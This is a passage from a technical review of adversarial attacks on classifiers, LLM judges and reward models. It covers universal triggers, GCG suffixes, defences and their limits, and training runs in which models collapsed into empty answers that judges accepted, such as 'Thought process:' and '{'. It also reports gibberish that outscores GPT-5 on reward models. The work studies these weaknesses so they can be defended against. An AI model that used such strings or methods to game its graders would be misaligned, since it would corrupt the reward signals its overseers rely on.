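Automatic measures are poor at checking whether an edit has changed the right answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" raises the perplexity from 137 to 237, while the harmless misspelling "goodd" raises it to 1,045. A perplexity limit would therefore reject the harmless edit and accept the one that reverses the meaning. Similarity scores can also miss changes in meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1 for altered claims that fooled a RoBERTa fact-checker, although human evaluators found that very few such claims had kept their meaning.

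Larger studies with human readers show that many published attacks fail this test. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of unaltered ones, so the edits probably changed or obscured the sentiment of about one review in six. They also recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. For two of the attacks, people's labels were little better than guesses, while for four others their accuracy was not significantly lower than on unaltered reviews.

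Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied a stricter standard to examples from 14 attack methods. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators gave it the same label as the original text, and about 90% failed. ELECTRA, one of the stronger models of the time, averaged 93.16 on the normal tests but only 41.69 on the examples that passed, so it still made real mistakes once the invalid examples were removed. The low score doesn't show how common such texts are, because Wang and colleagues had selected the automatically generated examples for fooling several similar models.

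The second condition works differently for a judge of factual claims. The sentiment of a review depends on its words, so an attacker who adds words can easily change the right answer. But a bridge's safety does not depend on what anyone writes about it, so a debater can write a whole speech without changing the right answer. The hard part is then deciding whether the judge is at fault for an error. The error is reasonable if the speech contains misleading evidence that would persuade any careful reader, but it shows a weakness in the judge if a careful reader would not be fooled.

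A coherent exploit also doesn't have to be universal. A debater writes new text for each question and can reuse a style or strategy with different words. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, using a language model to rewrite FEVER claims with common persuasion techniques, such as appeals to popularity or deliberately vague wording. Annotators then labelled a sample of the rewritten claims without seeing the originals. Leite and colleagues dropped eight techniques that too often changed the correct label. With the remaining 15, about 90% of the claims kept their original label and fewer than 1.5% switched between true and false.

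The fact-checking models received the correct evidence along with each claim.

| Version of the claim | RoBERTa | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Random persuasion technique | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Most damaging of 15 techniques | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

The neutral paraphrases came from the same language model and did much less harm, so the persuasive style accounts for most of the drop in the third row. Some of that drop may come from the one claim in ten that no longer had a clear label. Even if RoBERTa got all of those claims wrong, they would not explain about 8 of the 18 points it lost.

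The last row is harder to interpret because a rewrite can change a claim's correct label. If each rewrite has an independent 10% chance of doing so, about four in five claims will have at least one such rewrite among their 15 versions. An attacker who keeps the most damaging version may often choose one whose correct label has changed. Vague wording, the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted, is also a common source of disagreement among human fact-checkers.

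When RoBERTa had evidence available, random persuasion mostly made it reject true claims, which happened 39% of the time. It accepted only 7% of the false claims it had previously rejected, but this rose to 76% when the attacker could test every version and keep the best. A writer in training is somewhere between these two attackers. It can't compare 15 versions of every claim before submitting one, but over many attempts it can learn which styles the judge tends to accept.

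## Whether larger models and adversarial training remove the weakness

Most of the classifiers in the trigger experiments were small networks trained for a single task. Developers now usually start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, then train it on labelled examples. Pretraining does not remove the weakness. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models* (2023) applied Wallace and colleagues' search to small pretrained language models. A five-token trigger cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger to 0.4%.

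Much larger models might resist these attacks better, or training on attacked texts might correct the weakness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas on classifiers of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

### The scaling experiments

Howe's team built classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They replaced each model's next-token prediction layer with one that scores two labels, and trained each classifier on 20,000 examples. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

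The six tasks were detecting spam, classifying film reviews, checking whether two passwords match, finding the longer of two words, picking the more helpful of two conversations with an AI assistant, and picking the more harmless of two such conversations. The last two are very close to what a judge model does.

Each attack appends a ten-token suffix to the text. The random attack tries up to 1,280 suffixes of random tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of HotFlip, tests 128 token replacements in each round from a shortlist chosen using gradients and keeps the best. GCG searches for a new suffix for each text, which is easier than finding one that works on all texts, so a universal trigger of the same length would usually do worse.

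The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier mislabels after the attack. Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand to confirm that the suffixes had not changed the correct label, but some cases are debatable. One suffix adds "They say you're too moronic" to the end of the conversation that was originally the more harmless of the two. A reader might think the assistant had insulted the user and change the label too.

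### What size does on its own

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the task of classifying word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

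Helpfulness and harmlessness, the tasks closest to a judge's work, seem to have been among the easiest to attack. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten rounds on reviews, spam and passwords but only two on the other tasks, to keep the success rates from clustering at 0% or 100%. No classifier reached 75% accuracy on helpfulness or harmlessness even without an attack, so many of the correct answers were probably close calls that a small change to the input could reverse.

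The low figure for the largest Pythia model may also be unusual. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for ten rounds on film-review classifiers built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B. The attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. Even random ten-token suffixes, with 500 tries per review, succeeded 73% to 98% of the time. Trial and error is therefore enough to fool a fairly large classifier, although real reviews would hardly ever end with such suffixes.

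Larger reward models are not consistently more robust either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three versions of one well-regarded reward model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion version generally took the most edits to fool, and the 8-billion version was the most likely to raise an answer's score after an unrelated sentence was inserted.

More computing power helps the attacker much more predictably. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues found that the results roughly follow

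$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the computation doubles the odds and raises the success rate to 18%, and ten times the computation raises it to 53%. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker stopped early.

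Two studies from autumn 2026 tested Jev, a current model that answers yes-or-no and similar questions and gives a probability for its answer. *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that distracting sentences, synonym swaps and older search-based attacks barely affected it. But *FlipJev* (2026) found short universal suffixes that reverse its confident answers about emails and other texts. In one case, a seven-token suffix changed Jev's answer from "yes" with 99% confidence to "no" with 77% confidence.

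The search in *FlipJev* uses only the model's answers, not its gradients. Unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", the suffix in this example is also readable. It is a short question that mentions the answer "no", and it works a little like a leading question, but it gives no information about the email and no reason to change the answer.

### Search, label and retrain

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, gives each attacked text the original text's label, and retrains the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. The retrained model has different weak spots, so the developer repeats the process.

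In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those with the highest loss. They also gave GCG more iterations as training went on, because with fewer, it soon stopped finding successful attacks.

After five rounds of adversarial training, GCG's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed the same or improved. The quicker training in the HotFlip experiments had left HotFlip succeeding about 70% of the time. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of protection, but each round required so much more computation that they used more overall.

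Most of that computation goes into searching for tokens. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by altering the numbers the network computes internally, which can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that this method needed about a twentieth of the computation per training step. The table gives GCG's success rates in their tests.

| Classifier and task | No defence | Trained on attacked texts | Latent adversarial training |
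|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 97% | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 99% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 97% | 19% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 96% | 11% | 29% |
| Pythia-1.4B, passwords | 92% | 4% | 88% |

Latent training worked very well on film reviews but hardly at all on passwords. The password prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens, and He et al. suggest that the method works poorly when the suffix is about as long as the text. The attack in these tests stopped after ten rounds, and Tamber et al. warn that an attack with a small budget can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

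### Attacks unlike those in training

Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against GCG for at most 60 rounds. Sixty rounds would produce only 12,000 attacked texts, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible ten-token suffixes. Protection against the rest depends on what the model learns from the examples. It might learn to classify an email by its content, or only to ignore odd tokens at the end. Both rules fit the training examples, but they give different results on a new kind of attack.

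Howe and colleagues also tested models trained against GCG suffixes on other attacks. The models resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix from tokens that are likely under a small language model. When GCG placed its tokens 90% of the way through a spam email, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When GCG placed them at the start, no model was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's retrained model had failed similarly, after learning to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

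The position of the adversarial tokens also matters without any defence. These classifiers base their output on the network's representation of the last token, which nearby tokens tend to affect most. On film reviews, GCG fooled He and colleagues' undefended Pythia model 97% of the time with the tokens at the end of the text, 58% near the end and 26% at the start. Their less compute-intensive form of latent training cut the success rate from 97% to 26% at the end, but only from 26% to 24% at the start.

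A defence against a strong attack can still fail against a weaker one. When He and colleagues applied the same lower-compute training to Qwen2.5-3B, GCG's success rate fell to 26%, but random suffixes still succeeded 38% of the time. The random suffixes seem to have exploited the model's tendency to relabel negative reviews as positive, which GCG had not fully exposed.

Tamber and colleagues compared unreadable attacks with readable ones. One of their tests used rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a search query. The unreadable attack, HotFlip, swapped tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, for up to 512 steps. The readable attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted as a success if the passage's score rose at all.

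| Reranker's training | HotFlip success rate | Average steps needed | Success rate of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| Against HotFlip swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| Against inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Several methods combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

Training against HotFlip, which swaps tokens, almost tripled the number of steps the attack needed but did not protect against inserted sentences. Training against inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made HotFlip slightly more effective. Reward models were a partial exception, since training them on inserted sentences also made token swaps harder. Combining the methods gave broad protection, but only against attacks that the developers had thought to include or similar ones.

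Language models used to grade students' answers show a similar split. *GradingAttack* (2026) tested several and found that the Qwen2.5 models resisted token-level attacks better than the others but were more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language. A test that uses only gibberish could therefore overstate how well a grading model resists attacks written in ordinary language.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that triggers optimised on one safety-trained language model often do not work on others, so a trigger that works across many inputs may still fail on a different model. Transfer probably depends on whether the trigger exploits a weakness the models share, as "nobody" did in entailment, or a quirk of one network.

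### The cost of attack and defence

Since both sides benefit from more computation, Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly their costs rise. For each model, they estimated how much computation $A$ the attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. A straight line on their logarithmic chart corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their spending. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training budget would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. The exponent was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

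But increasing model size improved the defender's position relative to the attacker's. Howe and colleagues conclude that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this trend continues with much larger models. This conclusion extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and assumes an attack similar to the one used in training.

The comparison also depends on how often each side has to run its computation. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments runs a new search for every text. With a universal trigger, the attacker could reuse the result of one search on any number of texts.

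### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It targets nonsense directly and needs no examples of attacks. The developer only has to set a threshold, usually by measuring the perplexity of ordinary text.

A filter that averages perplexity over the whole text can miss a short trigger. Suppose an email has 490 tokens with a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds ten tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole email rises only to about 23. A windowed filter measures a few tokens at a time, so the ten strange tokens stand out.

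*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two versions of a perplexity filter on gibberish suffixes, and both caught every suffix. But the filters also rejected some ordinary requests, and the paper calls perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed". When the attacker also searched for suffixes with low perplexity, up to 32% of them got past a windowed filter.

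Filtering did much worse in a later test on routers, which are classifiers that decide whether to send a question to a cheap language model or an expensive one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that a filter caught 97% of the questions with an added trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. After the attackers added low perplexity as a goal of their search, the same filter caught none, and the triggers worked about as well as before.

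Even the original 3% false-positive rate could be a serious problem. If one question in a thousand contains a trigger, a filter with these error rates would catch 97 attacks among 100,000 questions and flag about 3,000 harmless ones. It would also wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which evaluates defences for Google's language model, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A judge with such a filter might reject a correct proof because of its notation.

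Howe and colleagues had trouble finding a usable perplexity threshold. They measured perplexity in ten-token windows for 21 spam and harmlessness texts before and after a BEAST attack. The highest perplexity rose in only two texts, because most of the originals already contained a stretch at least as improbable as the suffix the attack added. The average rose in nine texts and fell in twelve.

Readable attacks are even harder to filter. In the Gemini evaluation, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a misleading sentence can be as predictable as an accurate one. Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number is ordinary English, and a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject many of the Wikipedia paragraphs around it.

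## Language-model judges that accept answers with no content

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that a few extra words could push a language model that grades from written instructions towards top marks. They were testing whether such a judge might be harder to fool than a classifier trained for one task, because it can apply an instruction such as "rate this summary from 1 to 5" to any text, however odd.

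### A phrase that raises any grade

Raina and colleagues searched for their phrases on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, which rated article summaries and conversation replies. They tried each word in an English word list at the end of the texts, kept the one that raised the average score most, then chose the next word the same way. They used only the judge's scores, without gradients, and needed just 40 summaries or 24 replies.

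On new texts, adding four words raised the average overall score from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5 for replies, and from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries. Almost any text with the phrase ranked above all the unaltered texts it was compared with. The phrases also raised the scores given by Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, which were not used in the search. This effect was strongest when the judges rated how well a reply continued the conversation, and weaker when they rated overall quality. All of these judges are now several generations old.

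The phrases had much less effect when the judge compared two texts and picked the better one. Adding four words chosen for this task raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the phrases work better on a judge giving a single score because it has no other text to compare the strange one with.

Comparing responses does not fully protect a judge, however. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses. The attackers designed the whole response, while Raina and colleagues only added a few words to an existing one.

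Raina and colleagues also tried to detect their phrases by perplexity, using a test set in which half the texts had a phrase attached. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text as an attack would have scored 0.67, so the lowest of these scores is barely an improvement.

### Training runs that stopped producing answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit found by accident, whereas Raina and colleagues had searched for one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues were training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given each question with its reference answer and only had to decide whether the response reached the same answer, which should be far easier than judging an essay.

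The training run collapsed. When Zhao and colleagues gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:" and another 3% contained only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

Real solutions often begin with such phrases, so a model can produce an empty answer by chance if it stops after the opening. If the judge rewards that answer, the model will stop early more often.

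*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collapse in a model trained on mathematics. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a small judge model rechecked the answers the program rejected. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades for the trained model's answers later fell steeply. The model was outputting a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

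This case shows that a model can arrive at nonsense without a deliberate search. The model had no access to the judge's gradients, yet it ended up writing text that no reader could make sense of. However, it started as a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and such a model may produce stray symbols more often than one already trained as an assistant.

Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the exploited judge to recognise correct answers in unusual formats, which raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. The less accurate version without this training was not exploited in the same experiment. A judge's accuracy on real answers therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how it handles empty ones.

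### How often judges accept an empty answer

After their failed run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content: a blank, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in four languages. The instructions told general-purpose judges to print "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so accepting any of the ten was a mistake. The table gives the false positive rate, averaged over the ten responses, on three of the five datasets.

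| Judge | Questions from many subjects | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet was almost never fooled in the first column, but it accepted a blank answer to 56% of the competition problems. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern and made the fewest mistakes on those problems. A judge that passes this test in one subject may therefore fail it in another.

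The exploit still works after small changes of wording. Zhao and colleagues collected 1.5 million short sentences and single words from an encyclopaedia, a dictionary and worked solutions, then picked a few that were similar in meaning to the original phrases, without testing any on the judge. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as the answer to 50% of the school mathematics questions, and "Let me solve it step by step." to 43%.

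Many phrases that people write every day can fool these judges, so a model in training doesn't have to find one exact string, as it would with "zoning tapping fiennes".

### When the judge solves the problem itself

Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest. But it was useless as a judge, because its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on real answers was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters accepted many more empty answers. Those with 7 to 14 billion accepted few and graded well, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

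Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the rise among the largest models. Such a model may solve the problem itself, find that its solution agrees with the reference answer, and print "YES" without properly checking the response. They noticed Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally doing this. If they are right, the error should become rarer when the judge isn't given the question.

Removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate from 88% to zero on school mathematics, from 54% to zero on competition problems, and from 51% to 5% on the questions from many subjects. On a fifth dataset, of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must also be causing errors there.

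Other experiments give mixed support. Huang and colleagues also left out the question when they tested general-purpose judges, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their empty and misleading answers on average. However, when Lyu, Zhao and Qin left out the question in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 mathematics problems. Without the question, the same model had accepted that phrase at most 12% of the time on the mathematics datasets used by Zhao and colleagues, so the rest of the prompt must also matter a great deal.

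Asking the judge to reason before its verdict had equally uneven effects. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a majority vote over five attempts.

| Judge and dataset | Verdict only | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, many subjects | 51% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, school mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 13% | 88% |
| LLaMA3-8B, harder mathematics (MATH) | 86% | 43% |

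The two increases are on school mathematics, the easiest of the mathematics datasets. This fits the idea that the judge solves the problem itself, because a judge with room to reason can usually answer an easy question and confirm that the reference is right.

On this account, an empty answer such as "Thought process:" may fool a judge simply because it contains nothing that conflicts with the reference answer, whereas a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" pushes a classifier away from a verdict that the review supports. If so, phrases like "Thought process:" should fool judges less often when they accompany a definite wrong answer.

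Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested strings both as complete responses and as additions to wrong solutions. When the complete response was the single word "Okay," Qwen3-30B accepted it on 85% of the MATH problems where it had correctly rejected a wrong answer. With strings added to the end of a wrong solution, the Qwen and Gemma judges had false positive rates of at most 23%. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers many strings, but it suggests that most of these judges do reject a wrong answer when the response contains one. Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, was an exception at 58%, though much of its weakness involved formatting marks that a developer could remove before grading.

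### Teaching a judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by adding training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically introduce a solution without giving an answer, as in "we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors". They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained two judges on the mixture.

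The two retrained judges accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the answers with no content on average across the five datasets. In the worst case, a judge accepted one phrase on one dataset 5.4% of the time. The added training data contained none of the ten test phrases, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of banned strings. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

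The 20,000 added openings may explain only part of the improvement. An earlier judge from the team that built the 160,000 ordinary examples already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, though its worst case was 11.5%. Training on comparisons between real answers and references seems to remove most of the weakness, and the added openings seem to help mainly with the phrases that still fooled the judge.

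A judge that rarely accepts the ten known phrases could still accept others. Li and colleagues retested one of the repaired judges with a large collection of strings found on other models. At least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of the problems, depending on the dataset, compared with almost none for the original ten. This test allows many attempts at each problem, so a model that writes one answer at a time would succeed far less often. When they added the strings to wrong solutions, the repaired judge rejected every solution.

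They also retrained a judge of their own and used it to train models, which is a more direct test. With the ordinary Qwen3-30B as the judge, five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. With the retrained judge, no run collapsed on either dataset. The models had not been given any of the strings, so those that collapsed arrived at such answers through training.

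Huang and colleagues recommend using judges trained to print a verdict without writing out any reasoning. They used one called xVerify in a full training run, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunities to influence the judge. But leaving out the reasoning can't be enough on its own, because LLaMA3-70B also printed only "YES" or "NO" when it accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers. xVerify's training for this specific task is probably at least as important.

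### Which empty answers a model finds in training

A judge may accept an empty answer that no model in training ever writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore combined the judge's error rate with the model's habits in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in one training step, $p$ is the share of responses that consist of a particular empty answer, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that answer. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its 256 responses per step, and the judge accepts "{" on 63% of problems, the exposure is about 3.2 rewarded responses per step.

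The small model in Lyu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote empty answers on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories they were looking for. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than one every 30 steps, and the unmodified model exploited no judge within 300 steps. To study this exploitation, they had to plant empty answers in the data used to train the model before the main training.

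With planted answers, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs. The empty answer whose use rose sharply first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. In two later runs, for example, the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than "{", but the model wrote "{" more often, and use of "{" rose sharply first.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, an accepted "{" may be the only success in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, several real solutions usually succeed too, and the reinforcement is less than half as strong.

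Empty answers rarely arose naturally in Lyu and colleagues' study, which is hard to reconcile with the collapses that Zhao's, Huang's and Li's teams saw without planting anything. The starting model may explain the difference. Zhao's and Huang's teams began with a larger base model, whereas Lyu's team used an instruction-tuned assistant, which may be less likely to leave an answer blank.

Banning a specific string only briefly delays the problem. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with a rule that rejected the first empty answer to become common. In both, a different empty answer replaced it, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

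They also tested two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the 471 problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, which shows that a recent judge can still be highly vulnerable to a particular string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected the other 12 strings every time. The newer model therefore almost never accepts these strings, at least when the prompt leaves out the question.

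### Readable text without an argument

"Let's solve this problem step by step" is a complete English sentence, and the right verdict on it is obvious because it gives no answer. It meets the test for coherent exploits better than any of the triggers for sentiment classifiers. A perplexity filter would do little to stop it. Li and colleagues measured perplexities of 1 to 100 for their strings, compared with millions for strings from gradient searches.

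But the sentence makes no claim that a reader could assess, and nobody grading by hand would mark it correct. The judge's error is accepting a response that contains no answer, rather than accepting a false claim. These collapses are strong evidence for part of the reachability claim, since ordinary training did lead models to outputs that a judge wrongly accepts. They are much weaker evidence about arguments, because the models reached those outputs by no longer writing arguments.

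Such a collapse is also easy to detect. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, runs in which an empty answer took over finished in about half the usual time because the responses were so short. Developers have started to guard against the problem in their judge prompts. One prompt in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the instruction to answer "No" to anything empty, malformed or made up of placeholders. This may help, though Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted a colon despite instructions to reject incomplete solutions.

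Neither precaution would catch a wrong answer that comes with reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that grade answers about images as well as text. Plausible explanations made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept an answer.

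## Reward models that score gibberish above good answers

The empty answers that fooled judges in training were made of ordinary words and symbols, but reward models can also give very high scores to long strings that nobody could read. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce such strings, and nearly all of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same requests.

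In the search, a language model wrote responses to users' requests, and a fixed rule then turned the readable text into nonsense by replacing its tokens with others. The reward model scored only the nonsense. The language model learned from that score alone, without the reward model's gradients.

A language model rarely writes nonsense on its own. The conversion turns every ordinary sentence it writes into gibberish, and each change in wording tests a different string. Zhang and colleagues tried two conversion rules, called A and B here.

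### Beating GPT-5 on a leading reward model

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from a family of reward models whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). It ranked first among the leading reward models compared in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with 84.1 points out of 100. In most of that benchmark, a reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would earn 25%. The wrong responses contain subtle factual errors, ignore an instruction or go off topic. People or language models wrote all of them to look like answers, so a high score on the benchmark is little evidence of how a reward model treats gibberish.

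Zhang and colleagues also attacked a Qwen-based model from the same family, which scored 78.4 on the benchmark. They tested each attack on 100 new requests, with eight responses per request. The percentages show how often a response scored above GPT-5's answer to the same request.

| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
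| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Gibberish, conversion A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, conversion B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |

The two reward models use different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable. A single score also means little without another to compare it with, because reward models learn from pairs. In the standard method, which Malik and colleagues describe, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses determine the probability that response A is the better one:

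$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

This is the softmax function again, with the two responses as labels. A lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 88%. A lead of 16 points, roughly the gap between conversion A's gibberish and GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model, gives odds of about 9 million to one in favour of the gibberish.

With conversion B, the worst of the eight responses to each request averaged +42.78 on the Llama-based model, and the best averaged +44.54, so the high averages did not come from a few unusually high-scoring strings. The writer had learned to produce high-scoring gibberish for almost any request. This makes the attack similar to a universal trigger, although it generates a new string each time.

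One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The gibberish response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

### Most gibberish scores badly

One possible explanation is that reward models are trained mainly on sensible responses, so their scores for anything else might be arbitrary and often very high. Feng and colleagues' work on overconfident classifiers makes this plausible. If this were the cause, almost any gibberish should score highly.

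The Llama-based reward model usually scores gibberish below good answers. Random token strings averaged −3.42, about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, and none of the 800 strings outscored GPT-5. If even one random string in 200 could do so, a test of that size would very probably have found one.

The conversion did not produce high scores by itself either. Before training, text converted with rule B averaged −18.15, well below the random tokens, and only about 1% of responses beat GPT-5. The rule stayed the same throughout training, so the 62-point rise came entirely from changes in what the writer wrote.

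The random strings scored badly even though they were as long as the longest responses the writer could produce. So length alone probably doesn't explain the high scores, although some reward models favour long answers.

Zhang and colleagues also cut conversion A's responses short at several points and scored the shortened versions with the Llama-based model. The shortest versions had negative average scores. The average was still only about +7 at seven-eighths of full length, but it jumped above +30 for the complete text. The high score therefore depends on a long stretch of a particular pattern, rather than on a few tokens that each add a bonus. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what the reward model responds to in that pattern.

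This jump makes a gradual drift from good prose to gibberish less likely. Even most of the pattern scores worse than a good answer, so a writer would gain nothing until it had produced nearly all of it. However, the test is incomplete because it used shortened gibberish and did not include mixtures of gibberish and good prose. The writer was also rewarded only for complete responses, so its training did not favour strings with high-scoring beginnings.

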